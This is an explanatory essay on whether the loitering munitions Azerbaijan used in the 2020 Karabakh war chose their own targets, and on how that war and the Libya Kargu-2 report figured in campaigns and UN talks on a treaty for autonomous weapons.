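# The 2020 Karabakh war in the debate over a treaty on autonomous weapons

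## Which weapons were used in the 2020 Karabakh war, and did any choose their own targets?

In 2020, Azerbaijan and Armenia fought a 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region in the South Caucasus that Armenian forces had held since the early 1990s. It began on 27 September with an Azerbaijani offensive against the Armenian lines. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes how Azerbaijani troops broke through on both flanks by the next day, pushed along the Iranian border and captured the city of Shusha on 8 November, which put the regional capital within mortar range. Russia brokered a truce on 10 November, under which Armenia gave up territory and some 2,000 Russian peacekeepers moved in. *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls Azerbaijan the clear military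 victor. Azerbaijan's drones drew most of the attention, and campaigners soon cited the war as a reason to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. How far the war supports that argument depends first on which weapons were used and how their targets were chosen.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, finds a target and destroys it by crashing into it. Many loitering munitions have a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each target before the weapon strikes. A munition used that way is not an autonomous weapon system, even if it flies itself.

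States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans certain weapons. The discussions began in 2013, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2016), a paper from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments. Since November 2017 they have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of CCW states that works by consensus and calls its subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

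### The drones and the loitering munitions

Much of the war's best-known footage came from the cameras of the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone that Azerbaijan acquired in 2020, perhaps as late as June. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 remotely, watches through its cameras and decides when to release one of its small guided munitions. The aircraft can then go on to another target or fly home. Barrie and colleagues write that it can stay in the air for 27 hours and that Azerbaijan sent it against Armenian radars and jamming equipment in the first days of the war. They also mention speculation that Turkish personnel operated some of the aircraft. That would matter for Turkey's part in the war but not for the question of autonomy, since people controlled the aircraft either way.

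The loitering munitions are the harder case. Azerbaijan had bought three types, all of Israeli design: the Harop, the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, by the political scientists Bode and Watts (2023), covers them most fully and takes its estimates of Azerbaijan's stock from SIPRI's database of arms transfers. Its companion volume, *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023), gathers technical details from brochures, official releases, press reports and social media. The table draws on both.

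| Munition and maker | Estimated Azerbaijani stock | Range | Endurance | Intended targets | Operator's role, according to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harop (Israel Aerospace Industries) | 50 | 200 km | 9 hours | Radars and air defences; also tanks, command posts and supply depots | Selects the target on live video; can abort |
| Orbiter 1K (Aeronautics) | 80 | 100 km | 2.5 hours | "Soft-shell and human targets" | Human in the loop; can call off an attack |
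| SkyStriker (Elbit Systems) | 100 | 100 km | 1 hour with a 10 kg warhead, 2 hours with 5 kg | Mainly armoured vehicles | Designates the target; can abort until two seconds before impact |

The makers' descriptions are less clear-cut than the last column suggests. Elbit calls the SkyStriker "fully autonomous" but, in the same sentence, limits it to striking "operator-designated targets". It seems to fly and track autonomously while a person chooses the target, although an Elbit official in 2017 described that choice as little more than dragging and dropping an icon on a screen. Trade journalists who covered the Orbiter 1K's launch in 2015 described a more autonomous weapon, one that could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently. They also described a "shoot and forget" mode in which the operator brings the aircraft home if it does not find its planned target. "Planned"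 suggests that someone has specified the target beforehand, but the journalists did not explain how, or how precisely.

Sources also disagree on whether Azerbaijan owned the Turkish Kargu, the munition later at the centre of the dispute over Libya. Barrie and colleagues include it in Azerbaijan's inventory, while Bode and Watts leave it out. Neither work describes a Kargu strike in Karabakh. Armenia had a few loitering munitions of its own, but they appear to have had little effect.

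### Two accounts of how a Harop attacks

The Harop is the most important munition in the argument about autonomy because writers have credited it with two quite different ways of finding a target.

In the version that its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), describes, a crew launches the Harop from a canister on a truck or a ship. The munition flies itself to a holding area the crew has set in advance and circles there, sending video over a two-way data link to a control shelter. An operator directs one of the circling munitions towards the target area and selects a target from the video. The Harop then tracks the target by itself, dives on it and detonates on impact. The operator can still break off the attack, after which the munition goes back to circling, according to Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile*. In customer demonstrations covered in The Jerusalem Post's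 *IAI exhibits upgraded HAROP suicide drone for clients*, the Harop circled for several hours before anyone selected a target.

So the machine navigates and makes the final approach, while a person chooses the target and permits the strike. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) fits this division, listing "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack" side by side. But it also says the Harop seeks, locates and identifies targets "without prior intelligence", and does not explain how much of this the software does before a person looks at the screen.

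The Economist's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* gives the other version, in which the Harop circles unsupervised. If an air-defence radar locks on to it, the munition follows the signal back to its source and blows up the radar along with anyone standing nearby. A person has decided to launch it and where to send it, but nobody looks at that particular radar and approves its destruction. A Harop working like this would be an autonomous weapon system. The Economist reports that in 2017 SIPRI counted the Harop among 49 deployed systems that could detect and attack targets without human intervention.

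It is doubtful whether the Harop has this second mode. IAI lists only a camera seeker, which works in visible light and infrared. Another IAI brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), calls the smaller Mini Harpy the only loitering munition with both a camera and a radar-homing seeker, which cannot be right if the Harop has both. An IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems* said the company made the Harop by replacing an older weapon's radar seeker with a camera and adding a human operator. However, Barrie and colleagues list "passive radar homing" among the Harop's sensors, and the trade site Airforce Technology mentions an anti-radar homing system. Bode and Watts also write that the Harop homes in on radars, although their catalogue entry lists only cameras.

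The manufacturer's account is probably more accurate, since IAI knows what it builds and has described several of its products the same way. It is not conclusive, because a company selling to foreign armies has reason to stress human control, and the brochures date from 2025, whereas Azerbaijan bought its Harops between 2014 and 2016. Those Harops could have had a different seeker.

### The Harpy, which does pick its own radar

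Part of the confusion comes from the Harpy, an older weapon with a nearly identical name. Some writers call the Harop the "Harpy 2". IAI began developing the Harpy in the 1980s as an anti-radiation weapon, which homes in on radar signals. Before launch, the crew programs an area to circle and the radio frequencies to search for. The Harpy flies there and, if it detects a matching signal, dives at the source without an operator supervising. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off and resumes circling.

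IAI advertises the Harpy as "fire and forget" and as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), and says on its website that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. The crew chooses a class of target and an area, and the Harpy selects which radar to hit and when. Many analysts therefore treat it as an existing autonomous weapon system, but Barrie and colleagues reserve the term LAWS for machines that can also tell legitimate targets from others in a complex environment and abort when the expected civilian harm is disproportionate. A device that only matches radio frequencies could hardly meet that test.

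Watts and Bode list Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users of the Harpy, but not Azerbaijan.

### Biplanes as bait: the strikes on the S-300s

The closest the 2020 war came to autonomous targeting was the destruction of Armenian S-300s, long-range Russian-made air-defence systems that depend on radar. Azerbaijan reportedly sent old Antonov An-2 biplanes towards the front as decoys. CSIS says Azerbaijan had refitted the planes with remote controls, while Barrie and colleagues say a crew took off, pointed the plane at the area of interest and parachuted out. In both accounts, the purpose was to make air-defence units switch on their radar to track or fire on the biplane, which would reveal their position.

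The defence analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, wrote that the Harop "picked up the radar signal" and flew into the target. If that is literally true, the drone's seeker selected the radar and no person approved it.

Another sequence fits the same events equally well. The biplane prompts the radar to transmit, and a surveillance drone or a listening post on the ground locates it. An operator then sends a Harop to the spot, finds the radar on the video feed, selects it and lets the munition dive. Barrie and colleagues report that Azerbaijan used surveillance drones to support its loitering munitions in the opening offensive, and they describe the biplanes only as a way to get Armenian air defences to reveal their positions. This second sequence doesn't require a radar seeker on the Harop, so it is more likely if IAI's description of its own product is accurate. But nobody has published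 a record of an engagement that would settle the question.

The number of strikes on S-300 air defence systems is uncertain. Barrie and colleagues describe one S-300, near the village of Shushikend, that loitering munitions destroyed within the first two weeks of the war. Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, claimed that his forces destroyed seven launchers, two guidance stations and a radar. CSIS repeats his figures but warns that he may have exaggerated them, or that some of the equipment may have partly survived. A video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop hitting a 36D6 "Tin Shield" radar belonging to an S-300 battery. It is about the best visual evidence of the Harop's role in the campaign.

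### What the footage can and cannot establish

A strike video can show that something hit a radar or a tank, but not how that object became the target. In the last few seconds, a munition homing on a radar may look identical to one that an operator is directing. Even footage from the munition's nose camera would establish only that a data link was working, and so that an operator could have been choosing the target.

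It is often unclear which munition struck a target. Volunteers at the website Oryx compiled long lists of Armenian tanks, artillery pieces, air-defence systems and trucks destroyed in the war, but Bode and Watts point out that such open-source material does not show which type of loitering munition caused each loss, so it could have been any type Azerbaijan had. The evidence that each type was used at all also varies. The evidence for the Harop includes the radar video and a statement by Hikmet Hajiyev, an Azerbaijani presidential adviser, that it had been very effective. Footage shows what seems to be a crashed Orbiter 1K. Reports of SkyStriker strikes remain unconfirmed, though Oryx recorded three SkyStrikers that Armenians recovered after they came down.

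Manufacturers' brochures describe what a weapon can do and how the maker recommends using it, but not how Azerbaijani crews used it, and the crews' orders are not public. Watts and Bode say the munitions may have latent autonomous features but acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone has used those features in the field.

Bode and Watts report that the makers of all three Karabakh munitions describe them as working with a human in the loop. They also find possible indications that all three could technically engage targets without a human assessment, perhaps through target-recognition software. They call the quality of human control in practice "uncertain".

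Their worry applies even if no strike was fully autonomous. An operator who has a few seconds and a small video image to approve the target a system presents is in the loop, but may not exercise much judgement. That is a reasonable concern about weapons with ranges of 100 to 200 kilometres, one of which its maker sells for use against people. It is different from the claim that the weapons chose their own targets, and it is hard to test in the Karabakh case because almost nothing is known about what the operators saw or how long they had.

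### The bus strike of April 2016

Azerbaijan and Armenia had already fought over Karabakh for four days in April 2016. *Karabakh* (Garibov, 2016), a report written weeks later, described what seemed to be the first known combat use of a "kamikaze drone". A video posted on 4 April showed what looked like a Harop, a drone of this type, above Armenian positions. According to Armenia's defence ministry, one hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven of them. An eighth died in hospital later that month. Azerbaijani sources said, without official confirmation, that the Harop made six accurate strikes in those four days, on targets including artillery, air defences and an assembly point for soldiers.

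Two years later, as diplomats gathered in Geneva for another round of talks, Time's *A Global Arms Race for Killer Robots Is Transforming the Battlefield* described the bus strike as a difficult case for regulators. The article said it was unclear whether the seven were the first people killed by a "killer robot", because the Harop could operate either autonomously or under human direction. Bode and Watts also leave the question open because they lack detail about the strike.

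However, the autonomous mode that Time describes attacks sources of radar signals, and an ordinary bus does not emit any. To choose the bus unaided, a Harop would have needed software that could recognise a vehicle on camera and permission to attack whatever it recognised, and no one has produced evidence of either. The Economist thought that the Azerbaijanis had probably piloted the Harops they used that year. That is more likely, and it would mean that a person saw the bus on a screen and decided to hit it.

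No public evidence shows that any weapon used in the 2020 war selected its target without a person, though some of the munitions Azerbaijan used may have been able to.

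## How did campaigners and researchers use the war to argue for a treaty?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations also called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was already asking for a treaty when the war began. It wants the law to require meaningful human control, under which people understand and decide where, when and against what force is used. Some writers used the war, in which loitering munitions helped to destroy an army's air defences, to argue for such a treaty. They usually mentioned Karabakh alongside Libya, after a UN report on Libya drew wide press coverage in May and June 2021.

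### What the UN panel wrote about Libya

The report, by the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya, is dated 8 March 2021. Paragraph 63 describes an offensive that Libya's UN-recognised government began in late March 2020 against the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish company STM, that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, for the Red Cross's casebook on the law of war.

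If the Kargu-2s attacked in that way, they were autonomous weapon systems, and their targets included people. But the panel wrote "or", so remotely piloted drones could have carried out every attack on the retreating fighters. Even if the Kargu-2s could attack without a data link, they may still have had one. The panel also did not write that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The Verge, in an article that Rešlová also reprints, took the words "significant casualties" from the panel's next paragraph and applied them to Haftar's troops. In the panel's text, the words seem to refer to the troops' Pantsir air-defence systems.

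Experts read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones at an American terrorism research consortium, told The Verge that the passage "heavily implies" an attack using machine learning. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that outsiders didn't know whether it had. He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

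Turkey denied the report. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, İsmail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 autonomously. He said that Turkish forces never engage a target they have not fully identified and that a human controls the flight towards it. He did not deny that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, and said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

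STM's advertising had encouraged the panel's reading. The company said onboard machine learning algorithms let the Kargu-2 respond to stationary or moving targets, and gave "vehicle, person etc." as examples. Bode and Watts wrote in 2023 that STM had "previously" advertised these features, which suggests the company had changed its description by then. A new description would not show whether the software had changed, or what it did in Libya.

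### How Karabakh entered the story

Kallenborn drew attention to the panel's paragraph in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it was probably the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon killing someone. On 29 May, Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* quoted him and listed the fighting between Armenia and Azerbaijan among recent conflicts with "an extensive use of drones of all sorts". Axios predicted that nearly any military force would be able to obtain truly autonomous drones, and ended with the calls for a global ban. It also shortened the panel's phrase "hunted down and remotely engaged" to "hunted down and ... engaged", omitting "remotely", the only word that hints at an operator.

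NPR's story of 1 June, carried by Connecticut Public as *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own*, was more careful. It mentioned Azerbaijan's armed drones to show that drone warfare was not new, and said the Libyan case would be new, "if confirmed", because no human was controlling the drone. It treated Karabakh as background and not as an early case of a drone operating without human control. NPR also quoted Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who did not see why the story had attracted so much attention when armies had used loitering munitions for "a while".

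The journalist Kelsey Atherton made much more of Karabakh in *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which Brookings published in August 2021. The article opens with a photograph of SkyStrikers on armoured vehicles in Azerbaijan's victory parade. Atherton argued that Azerbaijan's loitering munitions destroyed Armenian air defences, so its other aircraft could attack tanks with little risk. He called the munitions "expendable radar-seeking drones", though it is doubtful that the Harop had a radar seeker. He saw them as a bridge between today's guided weapons and future ones that need little human intervention, and thought that the attack in Libya might have been the first by an autonomous weapon on people.

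Atherton quoted Stop Killer Robots but did not call for a treaty himself. He discussed two remedies from a UN research institute. One was a full or partial moratorium, which he thought would be hard to achieve because so many countries already owned loitering munitions. The other was to have a soldier approve each target, which would make the weapons less useful where an enemy jams their radio links.

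### The campaign mostly cited Libya

The Stop Killer Robots campaign rarely mentions Karabakh in its own texts. Its coordinator, Wareham (2020), issued a statement on 2 November 2020, six days before Azerbaijani troops captured Shusha. She regretted that the pandemic had delayed the next Geneva meeting and asked states to open treaty negotiations in 2021. She did not mention the war, though it would have been the most topical example.

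Campaigners responded differently to Libya. In *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, which does not mention Karabakh, Stop Killer Robots presented the panel's report as proof that the technology "is here now and is being used without regulation" and called on states to negotiate urgently. It quoted paragraph 63 of the report but replaced the words about "unmanned combat aerial vehicles" with an ellipsis, so readers of that version would not know that the panel had named ordinary armed drones as an alternative.

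A few weeks later, on 29 June, the Stop Killer Robots coalition delivered its *Statement to the informal discussions on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) to diplomats. The statement welcomed proposals from 105 countries and urged them to agree a mandate for negotiations, but it did not mention the war in Libya or the one in Karabakh. Human Rights Watch (2021), a leading member of the coalition, also mentioned neither war in a briefing paper for that December's review conference. The paper argued from humanitarian law, ethics, human rights, accountability and security, and discussed arms races in general terms. The summary and opening chapter of Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) are about procedure, and argue that states should negotiate outside the Geneva talks because those talks work by consensus and have no deadlines.

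In 2021, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation in the coalition, published a study of ten weapons with autonomous functions. According to Bode and Watts, four were loitering munitions: the Drone40, the Kargu-2, the KUB-BLA and the Mini Harpy. The list thus includes the Kargu-2, the weapon from Libya, but none of the three types that Azerbaijan had bought from Israel.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the best-known advocates of a ban, also left the war out. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his spring 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, is about his years in the campaign. He wrote that autonomous weapons "are already being used in some current conflicts", but the only conflict he named was Libya. He wrote that Kargu drones had "autonomously" hunted down retreating fighters there, a word the panel did not use. He mentioned the "Harpy 2", another name for the Harop, only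 as an example of an explosive charge that engineers could already put on a drone.

Those who cited Karabakh were mainly journalists and academics, and the belief that campaigners built their case on it is largely an assumption. Campaigners probably preferred to cite Libya because a UN panel had used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" about it, and no comparable body had done so for Karabakh. Their case also did not depend on recent wars. In 2017, Russell had used an entirely fictional film, *Slaughterbots*, which the Future of Life Institute helped to fund, to warn diplomats about swarms of tiny killer drones.

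### "Here now"

The simplest argument that writers drew from these wars is that the weapons already exist, so states can't put off regulating them. This answered an old objection that such weapons were decades away. Russell wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that when he showed *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, the Russian ambassador told him such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Human Rights Watch itself had once estimated that they were 20 to 30 years away.

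The argument works for Karabakh only in a modest form. In 2025, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic announced a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard. The announcement, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists loitering munitions among weapons that have had "varying degrees of autonomy" for years, and says armies have used such weapons against limited types of targets, in limited areas and for limited periods. That fairly describes what Azerbaijan had, whether or not any strike was autonomous.

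### An operator who could be removed

Another argument is that these weapons could come to operate without human control. "The problem is autonomy is, at core, a matter of programming," Kallenborn told The Verge, in the article that Rešlová reprints. He added that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not a person is controlling it. If so, an army could remove the operator by changing the software or its orders, and other countries might not find out.

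Bode and Watts attribute this kind of latent autonomy to some loitering munitions. They quote officials at AeroVironment, an American manufacturer, who said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with its Switchblade "pretty much exists today". Armies also have a motive to use it, because a munition that needs approval to strike becomes useless when jamming cuts its link. Demir's denial also supports the argument, because by his account Turkish procedure, rather than any technical limit, kept the Kargu-2 from attacking autonomously.

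Bode and Watts want states to agree on rules while human approval is still normal, so it doesn't matter much to their argument whether a Harop crew in 2020 approved every target.

### Cheap weapons that spread

Supporters of a treaty also argue that autonomous weapons will be hard to contain once armies have them. Human Rights Watch points out that these weapons need no rare materials and are easier to mass-produce than nuclear weapons, so they could reach armed groups that care little about civilians. The war fits this argument quite well, because a fairly small state used imported loitering munitions to do work that otherwise requires an expensive air force.

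Bode and Watts cite an estimate by the analyst Dan Gettinger that the number of countries producing loitering munitions rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022. They also report that a Switchblade 300 probably costs around $50,000, against an estimated $32 million for some versions of the American Reaper drone. Prices vary a lot with the warhead and sensors, though, and the Switchblade is far smaller than a Harop. Production has also spread to Azerbaijan, where the Israeli company Aeronautics formed a joint venture in 2009. In 2016 the partners extended their licence to cover the Orbiter 1K.

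Russell's version of the argument in Issues in Science and Technology is more extreme and has less to do with Karabakh. He fears palm-sized quadcopters that could kill with three grams of explosive, and he imagines a million of them in one shipping container. He argues that they would be a weapon of mass destruction because no person would need to supervise each one. He therefore discusses, without much enthusiasm, a compromise that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. A Harop carries 51 pounds of explosive, so that compromise would probably leave it legal.

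### Bode and Watts on the falling standard of control

The most detailed argument concerns what armies come to accept as human control. Bode and Watts published it in May 2023 in collaboration with Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for a treaty. They also support a treaty, so they were not neutral about the policy conclusions of their research, though this does not discredit the research itself.

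They start from the idea that standards develop through practice as well as negotiation. If armies keep buying and using weapons that leave the operator with little time or information, and nobody objects, that level of control becomes acceptable. They think this has been happening with loitering munitions since the 1980s, without states acknowledging it.

Bode and Watts's catalogue covers 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. They included eight Israeli and four American models because those countries had led the field, then added models from newer producers such as Turkey, China, Russia and Poland. They left out Iranian models such as the Shahed-136, partly for lack of data and partly because it was unclear whether these count as loitering munitions. They wrote a description of each munition, covering how automation helps it move, find targets and attack them, whereas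 earlier researchers had coded the features of hundreds of weapons into datasets. The catalogue describes the weapons as of early 2023.

At least 16 countries had acquired munitions listed in the catalogue. Of the 24 munitions listed, 14 were meant for use against people, among other targets, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in populated areas. Bode and Watts found references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3. Most manufacturers said their weapons had a human in the loop.

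Their first concern is how good that human control is. The crew of a loitering munition can launch it without knowing exactly what it will hit, or where and when. Conditions may change before it reaches a target and the operator has to decide whether to attack. A soldier near the front may have to decide under fire and may trust the software too readily. The Polish manufacturer WB Group claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once. Bode and Watts use a scale of human control based on the work of the roboticist Noel Sharkey. It starts with a person who deliberates over each target, followed by one who picks from a list, one who approves what the software has found, and one who has only a short time to veto an attack. The last level involves no person at all. In manufacturers' brochures, "human in the loop" can mean either deliberating over a target or merely approving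 one.

Campaigners and researchers are also concerned about the use of these weapons against people and in towns. Software that recognises tanks will rarely mistake a civilian vehicle for one. It is harder for software to recognise whether a person is a lawful target, and a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer one.

Their remaining concern is that a munition could affect a wide area even if its warhead is small and accurate, because it might hit anything within range that matches its programmed target profile. They put that range at up to 50 kilometres for anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions, though the Orbiter 1K and the SkyStriker can fly 100 kilometres. The danger is greatest if the munition attacks without approval, and much smaller if an operator really checks each target.

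Bode and Watts use Karabakh, Libya and Ukraine as case studies of how armies are getting used to weaker control. In August 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross told the Geneva talks that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Rešlová also reprints that statement. Bode and Watts think loitering munitions are moving practice away from those limits, because they are mobile, can be aimed at people and have been used in cities.

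They want a binding treaty and recommend that states:

- keep and strengthen the requirement that a person assesses each target in real time;
- limit how long these weapons can operate and over how large an area;
- ban machine learning and other unpredictable algorithms from targeting;
- control the surroundings in which they operate, and keep loitering munitions that work autonomously out of populated areas;
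- ban autonomous targeting of people, and restrict targets to objects that are military by nature;
- publish more about how operators control these weapons and how armies train them.

The makers of Azerbaijan's munitions say that human assessment already happens, and the requirement would make it a legal obligation. The ban on targeting people could be more disruptive, because Aeronautics sells the Orbiter 1K for use against "human targets".

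## What part did the war play in the UN talks in Geneva?

The 2020 war seems to have had very little effect on the Geneva talks. It began two days after a session of the Group of Governmental Experts ended, and the next session that everyone accepted as official did not open until August 2021. By then, supporters of a treaty could cite the UN panel's report on Libya. The talks were also stuck because a single state can block a decision, a problem unrelated to either war.

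### How one state can block a decision

Any CCW state can take part in the expert group, which adopts its reports by consensus, meaning that no state objects. The group cannot make law. It reports to the annual meeting of CCW states or to a review conference, held about every five years, and only those meetings can open treaty negotiations. They also decide by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty at either stage.

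Because CCW decisions require consensus, states tend to choose wording that each side can read in its own way. In November 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a meeting document from the United Nations (2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so supporters of a treaty could treat the mandate as preparation for one, and opponents could accept it without committing to one.

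Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 5*, called this "consensus-as-veto" and complained that it stopped the majority from acting. Acheson works for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, whose disarmament programme, Reaching Critical Will, publishes the newsletter. Japan defended consensus to the UN in 2024, arguing that rules on these weapons will work only if the countries with the most advanced technology take part, and that consensus keeps those countries in the talks.

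Campaigners reply that a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that the United States had not joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions but had used them in only one strike since.

### The session that ended two days before the war

The expert group met from 21 to 25 September 2020. Delegates from 56 of the CCW's 125 member states took part, some in Geneva and others online because of the pandemic, according to a review of the session by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Member states had asked the group to recommend a "normative and operational framework" to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control".

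Some of the delegates' proposals dealt with features that loitering munitions already had. Ireland, citing a paper it had written with eight other states, wanted a person to be able to interrupt or deactivate a weapon's autonomous functions. Argentina wanted operators to be able to abort an operation at any point, and France wanted communication links to work throughout a weapon's deployment. The delegates discussed these as general requirements and did not mention particular weapons.

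Russia had stayed away from the September session. In the following months it objected to the mix of in-person and online attendance and insisted that the meeting had "no official status". The dispute contributed to the last-minute postponement of the CCW's annual meeting in November 2020, which would probably have been the member states' first chance to discuss the war together. They did not agree on a programme and dates for 2021 until April. Even the treaty's supporters later stopped counting the September session as a formal one. Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021) calls the August 2021 session the first formal one since August 2019.

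### Little trace of Karabakh in 2021

The group held informal discussions in June 2021 and formal sessions in August, September and December. It is hard to establish everything delegates said there. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists the speakers but not what they said, and refers readers to the UN's recordings.

Three editorials that campaigners published around these meetings do not mention the war. Moyes (2021), writing for Stop Killer Robots in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 2* before the August session, welcomed growing agreement that some autonomous weapons need to be banned and others regulated. He mentioned "significant developments in the international policy conversation" that year, but neither Karabakh nor Libya. Acheson (2021), in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 10*, did not mention either conflict when the review conference opened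 in December.

In the third editorial, in *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4*, Acheson (2021) attacked governments that said autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so nobody could know their risks, while also claiming that the weapons had real benefits. A recent war would have been an obvious reply to the first claim, but Acheson instead cited evidence of racial and gender bias in civilian algorithms.

An editorial leaves out most of what delegates say in a week, so someone may well have raised Karabakh in a speech. But if the war had been a major theme, campaigners who wanted a treaty would have had good reason to report it.

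Libya did affect the talks. As the review conference opened on 13 December, Farge (2021) reported for Reuters, in *U.N. chief urges action on 'killer robots' as Geneva talks open*, that pressure on the negotiators had grown, partly because of the UN panel's report on Libya.

The scope of the talks made Karabakh an awkward example. According to a brief by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, the CCW discussions exclude existing weapons. A delegate who cited the Harop, which Azerbaijan had owned for years, would have had to explain why it belonged in the discussion.

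The group had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. SIPRI's account of the 2021 sessions describes a proposal by the chair, inspired by France and Germany, to distinguish "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapon systems. Many delegations, though not all, thought the group needed a common understanding of what it was discussing before it could make progress.

There is also little sign that the war changed governments' positions. Thirty states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before the September 2020 session, and the United States already opposed a binding instrument. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, at least 20 individual states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argued for new law. India, Russia and the United States led the opposition. The war may have influenced some officials privately, but this division can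 be explained without it.

### The suppliers and the two armies

Turkish and Israeli companies supplied Azerbaijan's drones and loitering munitions. In the 2021 talks, Israel spoke on almost every day of the December session, and Turkey spoke several times in late September and early October. The speaker lists do not show whether either country mentioned the war.

In October 2026, Israel was one of only five countries to vote against a UN resolution calling for negotiations on a treaty, and it opposed binding rules again at the review conference in November. Turkey's position is less well documented. The Congressional Research Service's table of national positions groups it with Spain, Britain and the United States, apart from supporters of a treaty such as Pakistan, which suggests that Turkey did not support a ban at the time. In denying the Libya report, Demir did not discuss what the law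 should require.

Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan appears among the speakers in the September–October or December 2021 sessions. Armenia's absence is more striking because these munitions had destroyed much of its air defence in the war it lost, and it could have presented itself as their victim.

Armenia has since taken a position outside the CCW. On 24 February 2026 its foreign minister, Ararat Mirzoyan, spoke to the Conference on Disarmament, a separate body that also meets in Geneva. Alpha News' *Armenia places strong emphasis on responsibility of states* (2026) prints part of his speech. He called meaningful human control over military AI "of critical importance" and said that states cannot delegate decisions on the use of force to machines. Where autonomous weapons cannot reliably comply with the laws of war, he wanted "appropriate regulatory measures, including restrictions". He did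 not ask for a treaty in the published passage, and his remarks are compatible with either a treaty or national rules.

Mirzoyan did not name Karabakh in that passage. He came closest when he turned to the arms trade and said that states must not supply weapons if there is a risk that someone will use them to violate humanitarian law or deliberately harm civilians. Listeners could easily have thought of Israeli and Turkish sales to Azerbaijan, but he named no supplier and spoke of conventional arms in general.

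A new CCW protocol would not automatically have covered the two armies. Each protocol binds only the states that join it, and members of the convention do not have to join them all. In 2026 the convention had 128 members, while its protocol against blinding lasers had 111. Azerbaijan could therefore have stayed out of a protocol on autonomous weapons and kept using its Harops, even if the protocol banned them. A protocol that restricted exports might have limited Israel's sales to Azerbaijan, but only if Israel had joined.

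### From the failure of 2021 to the mandate of 2026

The expert group ended its December 2021 session without agreeing on any recommendations. The Sixth Review Conference only told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022, if there was enough money, as Human Rights Watch (2021) reported. Acheson had warned in September that the CCW might not be able to afford the conference itself. In a press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage".

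Supporters of a treaty then looked increasingly to the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and a majority can adopt resolutions. In May 2025 the Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Sierra Leone's foreign minister among the speakers. In a speech published as the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, told the meeting that autonomous weapons had gone from "a concern of the future" to "a topic of today" because weapons that need little or no human intervention were developing rapidly. The consultations did not replace the Geneva talks, and in den Bosch urged his own group to produce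 concrete results without delay.

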